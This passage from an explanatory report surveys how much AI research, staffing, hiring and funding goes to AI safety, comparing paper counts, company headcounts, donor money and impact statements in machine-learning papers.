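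The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled over those years, and their share of the total stayed between 5% and 7%. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, however, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025, while safety reached 6.4%.

To test the labels, Silva and Oduro gave samples to a model from a different company. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time. They agreed much less on whether safety or ethics was a main goal, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers then judged the disputed cases by hand and agreed with the original model in 29 of 34. This supports the original labels in those cases, but the check could not catch mistakes that both models made.

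Both conference counts classed 1.5% of papers in 2023 as safety, and their figures for 2020 to 2025 as a whole were 3.2% and 3.1%. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the counts were independent, because about 59% of the papers Silva and Oduro counted came from the same three conferences, and both teams used DeepSeek models and nearly identical classes. The agreement shows that the labels are repeatable, but not that the definition of safety is right.

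### Why the totals differ

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from five large AI companies and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of the papers, about one in eight, as safety and reliability research.

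| Count | What it searched | Years | What counted as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 1.2 million AI articles in English | 2017–2022 | Almost anything that makes AI work as intended | About 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794 papers at three conferences | 2019–2026 | Dangers from highly capable systems | 4.2% (8.3% in 2026) |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Dangers from highly capable systems | 3.1% (6.4% in 2025) |
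| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers from 11 institutions | January 2020–March 2025 | Safety and reliability, including products in use | 12.5% |

Much of the difference between 2% and 8.3% comes from the different periods the counts cover. Through 2022, the three-conference count includes 114 safety papers among 16,042, or 0.7%. ETO's figure for almost the same period is about three times as high. It seems low now mainly because the share of safety papers at the conferences has risen since.

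ETO's wider definition probably accounts for much of that threefold difference, though ETO also searched well beyond elite conferences. The effect of a definition is clearer when two teams label the same papers. Silva and Oduro agreed with only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety labels, but with 81% of their ethics labels. The two teams agreed that a paper belonged to either safety or ethics for 97% of papers at FAccT, an ethics conference, and 37% at NeurIPS, where robustness is a common subject.

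Strauss and colleagues found a high share largely because they divided by a narrower set of papers. They searched for terms such as "language model" and "GPT", which leaves out most of the computer vision and robotics papers that make up nearly half of ETO's total. They also looked only at institutions that do a lot of AI research, and they counted research on reliability toward the share.

The 8.3% figure is the best of these for judging how much attention leading machine-learning researchers now pay to severe risk. It is recent, it uses a definition close to the question, and the prompts and the model's reason for every label are public. It could still be too low, because some safety researchers rarely submit to conferences. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents said the Alignment Forum, a website, was the main place they shared research.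 The figure could also be too high, because companies keep much of their capabilities research secret, which makes safety's share of published work higher than its share of all work.

### Companies and universities

Secrecy matters most when comparing companies with universities. Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. They split each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. The companies' share is also higher if every paper counts in full.

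The 16% may reflect what companies are willing to publish as much as what they work on. A company has good reason to publish safety papers, which help its reputation, and to keep quiet about methods that improve its models. This could explain why the result is the reverse of what one might expect if commercial incentives pull companies away from safety. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues mention competition as a possible cause.

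Company papers also have influence far out of proportion to their number, averaging 78 citations each compared with 22 for university papers. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. The companies' lead would be larger if the database were not missing the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper.

The companies' choice of topics fits the incentive explanation better. Their safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while academics did nearly all the work on bias. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-stakes uses such as medicine and finance, or with problems that appear once people use a product, such as misinformation and persuasion. The share for universities was only slightly higher, at 6%. None of the papers studied whether people become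 addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them, although families had already sued one chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

These last figures are probably too low. Strauss and colleagues found the papers by searching for keywords, which for medicine included "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance". Their search would have missed a paper about diagnosing patients that used none of the listed words. The comparison between companies and universities is more reliable, since the same keywords would miss papers from both.

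In January 2026, Finke tried to compare how much of what AI companies publish is about safety. The sample was 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a Google model to classify each as about safety or not, from its title alone. Safety's share had risen at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but had fallen at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Finke thought Anthropic's share might have fallen only because its product teams had begun to publish more.

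Even that reading may go too far, and the count as it stands is no basis for ranking the three companies. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, the companies' margins of error overlap or nearly do, and the count probably missed many of Anthropic's safety posts. One reader objected in the comments on Finke's post that Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it divides its language model work between safety and other research. The same reader said the important figure is the share of work on the most advanced models that goes to safety, which nobody outside can calculate because the companies publish so little of that work. Finke had expected successful results to be published after about six months, but agreed to make a better version of the count.

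### What safety papers study

A few subjects dominate. The table compares the two conference counts for some of the largest and smallest topics.

| Topic | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2,328 safety papers, 2019–2026) | Silva and Oduro (2,182 safety papers, 2020–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended) | 457 | 398 |
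| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception (models that mislead their developers) | 34 | 14 |
| Control (limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned) | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that people can study them) | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |

Silva and Oduro conclude that almost none of the field's peer-reviewed work covers the catastrophic risks used to make its case to the public. They counted 28 papers on dangerous capabilities, scheming, control and biological risk, or 1.3% of the total. The three-conference count has 101 papers on the same four topics, or 4.3%. It is higher partly because it includes 2026, and perhaps partly because Silva and Oduro put 91 papers in a separate category for tests of harm and trustworthiness.

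By either count, conference papers that directly examine a catastrophe are rare. Other papers may still be relevant to one, because each paper was assigned a single main topic. A paper that studies the inside of a model to catch it lying, for example, would normally be counted under interpretability. Researchers also publish some work on control and scheming as preprints or company reports, which neither team counted. Still, the conferences where most machine-learning researchers publish contain very little on these subjects.

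The topics of safety papers have changed with the technology. In Silva and Oduro's data, research aimed at understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to about a third in 2025, as research on chatbot attacks and defences grew. Mathematical work on idealised agents fell from 18% to under 1%. But the two counts differ on which topic was largest in the early years. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* has adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, as the largest topic until interpretability passed it in 2023. Silva and Oduro classed such work on image classifiers as reliability, not safety. With only about 30 safety papers in 2020, a choice like that can change which topic ranks first.

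### Who writes them

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. By 2026 the number of linked papers had risen to 150, but they made up only about one in six safety papers. Papers with no known link rose from 4 to 804. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* concludes that most of the growth is coming from outside the dedicated organisations.

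Among the organisations identified, the training programme MATS led the most papers (48), followed by the Canadian institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The companies rank first when the count includes every paper with at least one author from an organisation, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Open Philanthropy was thanked in 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10.

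These counts are evidence against one version of the unfamiliarity explanation, that only a small circle has heard of the subject. Hundreds of researchers with no visible tie to a safety organisation now publish on it. Their publishing doesn't show that they accept the arguments for severe risk. Someone can write a good paper on getting past a chatbot's safeguards because the problem is new, takes few resources to study and is easy to measure. The researchers who did the count conclude that funders should now worry less about the number of safety papers and more about their quality and range.

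### The split between safety and ethics

Safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller measured this by mapping who had written papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched a list of safety or ethics keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They labelled each paper as safety or ethics according to its keywords, or as mixed if it had both kinds. They labelled authors the same way, based on all their papers, and mapped the 4,564 who had written at least two.

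About 83% of the links on the map joined authors from the same group. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected by five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

They also describe the links between the fields as fragile, but the evidence for this is thinner. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, compared with 53% when the labels were shuffled. Removing the 100 best-connected authors badly damaged those routes, but it did so in the shuffled networks too. Much of the dependence on a few people therefore comes from how co-authorship works in general.

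Two other details make the split look less stark. Just over half of the authors on the map had used keywords from both lists somewhere in their papers. Most of the papers that Roytburg and Miller counted as safety also did not meet Silva and Oduro's definition of it, so much of the gap Roytburg and Miller measured may be between ethics researchers and people who work on robustness, many of whom have no particular interest in catastrophe.

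Safety and ethics papers differ in content at least as much as in authorship. Silva and Oduro recorded whether each abstract mentioned any harm that AI does to people or social groups, even in one sentence. About 11% of safety papers did, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The safety figure barely changed as the field grew, but it varied by topic, from 2% for interpretability to 46% for outside audits.

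That comparison depends on a narrow definition of harm, which excluded papers that mentioned only catastrophic risk or only "harmful content" in general. An abstract about preventing human extinction would therefore count as mentioning no harm. The 11% fairly measures how seldom safety papers discuss effects on particular people today, but it is weak evidence of whether their authors care about harm.

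Nearly 94% of safety papers relied on automated scores, while about 1% studied people and 0.8% studied deployed systems. Ethics papers studied people or deployed systems several times as often, though still in a minority of cases. Researchers testing for a danger that has not happened yet have no victims to interview, which explains part of the gap but not why so few safety researchers study chatbots that millions of people already use.

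Silva and Oduro found the widest separation on the topic of race. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentioned it, and none named Black communities. Their definition classes most work on social bias as ethics, which made some of this separation inevitable. To avoid that problem, they checked how all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their label, described the harm. Only three described it in terms of safety. The others included studies of safety measures, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English.

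AI ethics and AI safety research seem to be moving closer in subject matter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The similarity grew over time, mostly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. The researchers warn that AI writing tools may have caused part of this increase by making abstracts sound alike.

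Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks they discuss. Few besides ethics researchers studied how a person can appeal against an automated decision, and few besides safety researchers studied how outsiders might tamper with the reward signal an AI agent learns from. Both groups studied opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and deliberate misuse, but often for different reasons. With opaque models, for example, ethics researchers wanted explanations that a rejected applicant could act on, while safety researchers wanted to monitor and control the model.

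Their sample may exaggerate the distance between ethics and safety research. All of their ethics papers came from two specialist conferences, whereas Silva and Oduro found about two-thirds of ethics papers at general machine-learning and language conferences. The papers at general conferences probably use methods closer to those of safety research, so including them might have shown more common ground.

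### Safetywashing

All these counts rely on how papers describe their own topics. That is a problem if work presented as safety research mainly makes models more capable, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They compared models' results on common safety benchmarks with training compute and with their overall capability score for chat models, which accounts for about 70% of the variation in test results. Many of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability.

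When a safety benchmark correlates with capability, a developer can improve its safety score by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues want to measure progress that improves safety more than it improves everything else. But a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

Some of the growth in the paper counts may therefore be capabilities research labelled as safety research. A classifier can detect from an abstract that a paper reports a better safety score, but not whether a larger model would have got the same score anyway. Nearly all safety papers use automated scores, so many of them could in principle be affected. The actual number is unknown, because many automated scores have little to do with capability, and papers on how a model works, or how to break its safeguards,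 may not be meant to raise a benchmark score.

As a precaution, Silva and Oduro put general gains in reliability in a separate class, citing Ren and colleagues as the reason. ETO was less likely to accept papers whose main evidence was benchmark gains, which partly protects its count. Without this, its count would be the most exposed because it is so broad. If authors were increasingly adding a line about safety to unrelated work, the share of papers with safety as a real goal should have fallen as the field grew. Silva and Oduro instead report that commitment to safety increased among safety papers, although this finding depends on their least reliable label and on what authors say about their own aims.

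A proper correction would require checking how each paper's method affects both safety and capability. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* considered a simpler option, scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but left it out because language models were bad at judging this and even human judges sometimes contradicted one another.

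## Counts of people and money

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences grew about fifteenfold, while the number of people working at AI safety organisations nearly tripled.

The headcounts come from Stephen McAleese, who has twice estimated the size of the field. In 2022 he counted about 400 full-time equivalents, 300 in technical research and 100 in governance, policy and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) raised the estimates to about 600 and 500 respectively. He found organisations using an AI research tool from Google, then looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and recent output and made what he called an intuitive guess at how many people worked on safety. In his count, the UK AI Security Institute was the largest organisation, with 50 technical staff and 25 others. More than half of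 the technical groups had five people or fewer.

Most readers who questioned the total thought it too low. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the analysis, an academic safety researcher pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that describe themselves as doing AI safety. That leaves out a university researcher who works only on safety in a group with some other name, and a language-model researcher who spends half the week on alignment. The commenter also thought the list was missing Chinese institutes. McAleese accepted the main point. He had already written in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that he suspected safety research was growing faster in universities than in new organisations. The conference data support him, since most safety papers have no known link to such organisations.

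Some of McAleese's counts are probably too high. The count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was 25 people, but one of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of them worked on anything specific to advanced AI.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years were all higher in his second post than in his first, suggesting that he may have missed people in the earlier count. If his 2025 estimate is too low by a similar proportion, the true number would be 50 to 100% higher. That correction is probably too large, because part of the increase came from a change of method. The newer model uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since its founding, so it lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010.

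### Inside four companies

A search published in March 2026 found 373 people doing safety work among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported the count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), which Mint reprinted in full as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Olson had asked the frontier developers for their own figures and received none, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business information from the web. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company sites and news articles.

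| Company | McAleese, September 2025 | Glass.ai, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 technical | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 technical, 10 governance | No separate figure |
| OpenAI | 15 technical, 10 governance | No separate figure |
| xAI | Not on the list | No separate figure |
| All four | 85 technical, 20 governance | 373 |

McAleese counted 25 people at OpenAI. Olson counted 254 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined, and published a separate number only for Anthropic. OpenAI's share of the 254 is very likely well above 25, but the exact gap between the two counts cannot be calculated.

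The counts differ mostly because they use different definitions. McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size from research agendas and publications. He conceded that he might have missed people, and one reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at over 40. Glass.ai also counted staff who keep AI tools secure or stop them from feeding users' delusions, safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Six months of hiring must account for some of the gap too.

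By McAleese's narrow definition, under 0.8% of the four companies' staff were technical safety researchers, or one for nearly 130 other employees. By Glass.ai's broad definition, 3.4% were safety workers, or one for about 28 others. The narrow ratio is rough because it compares the number of safety researchers in September with total staff the following March.

Neither ratio compares safety researchers with capabilities researchers, because the 11,000 include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If only a tenth of those employees did research of any kind, McAleese's 85 would be about one researcher in thirteen, which is still a small minority but a much larger share than one in 130.

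### Which side is growing faster

McAleese fitted growth rates of 21% a year for technical safety staff and about 30% for non-technical safety staff. One reader of the analysis compared the 21% with an estimate that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, which would mean that safety was falling behind. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and the number of machine-learning papers roughly doubled every two years.

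The comparison is less reliable than it looks. McAleese's model overestimates the number of people in the early years, so it understates growth. His two published totals for technical staff, 300 and 600, imply growth of 26% a year, but that overstates it because his second list was more complete than his first. On the capabilities side, OpenAI's 3,000 employees include all its ChatGPT sales staff. Safety's share of conference papers rose over the same period, so researchers as a whole were moving towards the subject even if the specialist organisations grew more slowly than the industry.

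Later figures from 2026 measure hiring rather than headcount. On 1 October LinkedIn said that demand for AI safety workers had risen 91% in a year (reported by the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo in *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*). LinkedIn's category includes technical research, policy and building safeguards into products, so it is even broader than Glass.ai's. Demand for engineers who install AI systems at customers' offices rose 226%.

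### What the companies are hiring for

Companies advertise jobs publicly even when they don't publish staff lists. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) reviewed the job openings at the leading developers in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the industry.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
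| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of the sales figure), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category at both companies. OpenAI was also advertising 21 jobs in chip design, 15 on a consumer device and seven in robotics. The chip jobs were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 openings in all, roughly 50 of them in research.

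Denain and Hutcheson give no separate share for safety. Commercial growth at these two companies created the most demand for people to sell existing products, and research of every kind was a small part of new hiring. These figures change the usual account, in which money draws people out of safety research and into capabilities research. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and that openings are a poor guide to who already works at the companies.

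The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists only jobs that it thinks could help to reduce the largest risks. In 2025, its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer such openings at OpenAI over the past year and more at Google DeepMind. By August 2026 OpenAI was offering a base salary of up to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment*. Anthropic was advertising alignment posts at $350,000 to $500,000 that autumn. Low pay cannot be what keeps people out of safety work at these companies, but it is unclear how many such posts they will choose to create.

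### Safety as part of everyone's job

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that 373 was too low. Anthropic gave the most detailed objection, saying that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that 119 badly understated the number of people whose daily work reduced risks from advanced AI.

Headcount is a poor guide to results. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions reliably may prevent more harm than a specialist who writes a report about it. Olson mentions in her column that one person was the main author of the long document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, and that about a dozen people at DeepMind did the core of the protein-folding work behind a Nobel Prize. She offers both as signs that companies get a lot of good publicity from a few people, but they also show that small teams can have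 large effects.

The companies weakened their case by refusing to supply better numbers. A company whose safety work is spread across many teams can ask its staff how they divide their time and publish the total. Ordinary engineers also have deadlines for shipping products, and someone with several duties besides safety can put safety last without anyone noticing. Glass.ai had already tried to account for scattered safety work by including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff".

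Anthropic later showed that a company can measure mixed work, in a report called *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally, so the true share is somewhat higher. It also cautioned that some safety research needs more human expertise than computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

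Even so, 6% is low for a company that describes safety as part of everything it does. The figure covers one week and depends on how Anthropic classified its own projects. In 2023, OpenAI promised a much larger share to one safety team.

### Grants, institutes and company budgets

Before Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Western donors gave $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. The writer expected the total to pass $1 billion within a year, once employees of Anthropic and OpenAI could sell their shares.

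Governments spend less, and very unevenly. Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American counterpart gets $10 million, according to Mint. At $1.30 to the pound, the British institute has between eight and nine times as much money, although most frontier developers are in the United States. McAleese guesses that the British institute has 75 staff and the American one has 10, which is a similar ratio.

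All these sums are small beside what the companies spend on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate it would spend close to $40 billion a year, or 65 to 160 times the estimate for all Western philanthropy on AI safety. Most companies do not reveal how much of this spending supports safety.

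Anthropic's spending on safety research can be roughly estimated, although its 6% applies only to research and much of its computing power serves customers. If research took a tenth of the $40 billion, safety's share would be about $240 million a year, excluding salaries. That is near the bottom of ChinaTalk's range for all Western donors combined. If research took a quarter, safety's share would be $600 million, at the top of the range. So a single developer, which also chooses the questions its researchers study, may well be funding as much safety research as all those donors combined, while spending a small fraction of its own budget on that research.

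Some funding is hard to classify as either capabilities or safety spending. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports, using figures from *The Economist*, that investors gave $23 billion to 29 new AI laboratories over about two years. Of that, $8 billion went to Safe Superintelligence Inc, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024. The company says it has one product, a safe superintelligence, and that it plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Counting the $8 billion as safety funding would make the total for that field many times larger. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is hard to classify for the same reason.

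### Political money

The industry has also paid to influence who writes the rules. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a political fund called Leading the Future. It supports candidates who favour AI and campaigns against those who want regulation, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). The fund started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards. These sums are not totals for the 2026 elections, but they give an idea of how unequal the two sides were at the start.

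Employees' political donations do not always match their employers' politics. Pho and Waldron (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that donations by OpenAI's staff lined up with those by Anthropic's staff. Donations are one of the few ways that people who build these systems back an opinion with their own money, so they are better evidence of concern than survey answers. However, they only cover people with money to spare and an interest in elections.

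Much more money could follow. Gifts worth a thousandth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation would come to $1.5 billion, more than twice the highest estimate of what Western donors gave to AI safety in a year. The founders' pledges are one likely source. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September with a public warning about superintelligence, has also pledged to donate his equity, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*.

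The field may have trouble spending such sums well. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of the frontier developers to put some of their new wealth into American politics, where they will find only a handful of advocacy groups, most committed to the same strategy. His example is a draft bill by two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, that would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and, in exchange, overridden many other state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that did not mention the bill's safety measures.

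Leicht admits that he liked the bill and grants that the groups had reasons. They expected a better deal later, and their allies, including trade unions and child-safety campaigners, would never have accepted the override. His more general complaint holds whether or not those reasons were good. A donor who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with that strategy has few places to give, and large sums arriving through a few visible channels could provoke a backlash against the whole subject.

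### China's missing donors

In China, it is hard to find any independent funding for AI safety work. A ChinaTalk writer who used to live in Beijing met many talented people there who would have liked to work on AI safety full time. Apart from underfunded doctoral programmes and a few jobs, they had no career path, so for most of them it stayed "more of a hobby".

*Forbes* counts 539 billionaires in China, with a combined $2.2 trillion. But Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67% of the US total. Most of the Chinese donations went to established causes such as health and education.

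Two laws from 2016 help explain this. The Charity Law gave charities a clear legal status but placed their work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which wants private money to pay for state-approved services rather than independent campaigns. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and puts the public security authorities in charge of the system. One researcher found that many Chinese non-profits got 80 to 90% of their money from abroad before the law, and about the same share from Chinese sources a few years after it. A foreign donor therefore could not simply send a grant for safety research in Beijing.

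The largest Chinese institutions that study AI safety are government bodies or have government backing, and all of them also do other work. Shanghai AI Lab, which comes closest to being an exception, accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on frontier safety, but it also builds its own language models. The Chinese counterpart to Britain's AI safety institute began in February 2025 as a network of people who already had jobs at universities and state institutes. McAleese's list gives it ten staff, which shows how easily a headcount can treat affiliates as employees.

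ChinaTalk concludes that material conditions hold back Chinese safety research more than ideology does. If so, the low share of safety papers in ETO's count of Chinese AI papers may reflect a lack of funding rather than a lack of concern, since researchers who care about safety but cannot get paid to study it will write about something else. The argument rests partly on personal acquaintance and private conversations, and it does not establish how many Chinese researchers would switch to safety if grants became available.

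State money also changes which questions people study. In the United States or Britain, a young researcher can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor any company yet thinks important. AI safety was one of these ideas until recently. Staff at a state body have less freedom to pursue such ideas, because they need official agreement that a problem matters before they can work on it.

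### The Human Genome Project's set-aside

A technology's funders can set aside a fixed share of their money to study its consequences, so that this research does not depend on donors or the goodwill of companies. The best-known example is the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA.

In 1988 James Watson, who led the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health, announced that part of its budget would go to the ethical and social questions it raised. The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications programme began in 1990. It received 3% of the institutes' genome budget at first and later 5%, and in 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum. The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, set aside about 3% of its own genome budget. The money went to lawyers, philosophers and social scientists who studied questions such as whether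 insurers or employers might use genetic tests against people. Their work contributed to a long debate that ended in a federal law against genetic discrimination in 2008.

The genome programme's 5% was similar in size to the 6% of research computing that Anthropic devotes to safety, but it funded a different kind of work. It mostly paid outsiders to ask what other people would do with the results. Anthropic's share pays for work inside the company, most of it presumably on the behaviour of its own models. The nearest equivalent in AI to what the genome programme funded would be ethics research and independent policy work. Five per cent of Anthropic's computing bill alone would be about $2 billion a year, more than three times the highest estimate for Western philanthropy on AI safety.

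A guaranteed share of the genome project's budget did not give its ethics programme much power. The programme never stopped the sequencing, and nobody expected it to. Critics complained that it depended on the project it was meant to examine and had no direct way to turn its findings into policy.

The genome project also needed relatively few people. A participant in the discussion of McAleese's count used ChatGPT to look up the number of researchers, got about 3,000, and took it as a sign that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another replied that having too few people on AI safety would be a much worse mistake than having too many. How much a society should spend is a question for economics, but the chosen amount was easier to set aside in the genome project than it would be in AI. Two government agencies paid for most of the American work, so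 a decision by each of them, and later one clause from Congress, was enough. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, and none of them can make the others set aside a share.

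## What papers and model reports say about harm

Capabilities researchers can consider harm without changing their research topic. In a face recognition paper, they can add a paragraph about what a police state might do with the method. A company can publish how often its new model gives dangerous answers alongside the model's mathematics score. Such passages take little time or money to write, so a lack of resources can hardly explain why they are missing.

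### One hundred influential papers

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality the writers treated as a merit. Performance, which usually meant beating earlier methods on a standard dataset, came up in 96 papers. Generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) came up in 89, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. Autonomy, justice and respect for persons came up in none of them.

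The team also recorded whether each paper discussed possible negative effects. Ninety-eight mentioned none, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it. The 98 included papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video.

The papers had little about benefits to society either. Sixty-eight mentioned no social need, and only four explained rigorously how the work would meet one. The researchers were writing for reviewers who judged technical results, and they seem to have mostly left society out from habit rather than to conceal anything.

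The 98% figure describes a small group of influential papers, which Birhane and colleagues chose because other researchers imitate such work. They did not present the figure as an estimate for the whole field. They also skipped the papers' middle sections, so they would not have counted a warning that appeared there.

Later studies have repeated only parts of this work. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Seven of the ten became more common in AI subfields. They did not look for negative effects, so their results cannot show whether the 98% has fallen. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic labelling and found that it missed values expressed indirectly.

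The closest recent evidence comes from music. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which fewer than 10% of papers on generating audio discussed any negative effect. It also examines 25 prominent AI music papers from the 2020s, 20 of which had at least one industry author. Thirteen of the 25 contained some kind of ethics statement, but only two of those raised copyright infringement. At ISMIR 2024, a music research conference, 13 of the 29 substantive ethics statements raised it. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of even mentioning copyright infringement.

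### The rule of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a broader impact statement in every accepted paper. The instructions told researchers to discuss both positive and negative outcomes, and the statement did not count towards the page limit. The change created a rough natural experiment that let people compare researchers' behaviour before and after it. The comparison is imperfect because criticism of AI was growing anyway, and no matching group of NeurIPS papers was exempt.

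*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications. The average statement was 169 words. The longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. In some, researchers described only benefits. In others, they denied any harm. One reads, "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". The paper gives no total for omissions and denials, but 27 statements indicated that theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. Efficiency was the most common topic counted,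 appearing in 30% of statements, mostly as a technical benefit. Bias appeared in 24%, privacy in 19% and effects on jobs in 6%. These figures include papers presented as reducing a problem, so the share of statements that acknowledged a risk of bias may be far below 24%.

The clearest count of how often papers discuss negative effects covers one subfield, adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on AI systems and defences against them. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined 91 such papers from NeurIPS 2020, of which 88 had a real impact statement. Forty-five of the 88 statements discussed negative effects. The most common worry, in 23 statements, was about security, usually that attackers would use the published method. Fifty-eight statements mainly repeated their paper's conclusions or plans for future work.

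Albert and colleagues also found 62 statements based on the assumption that making a system harder to attack is good, whatever the system is for. But a protester trying to hide from a face-recognition camera might want the system to be easier to attack.

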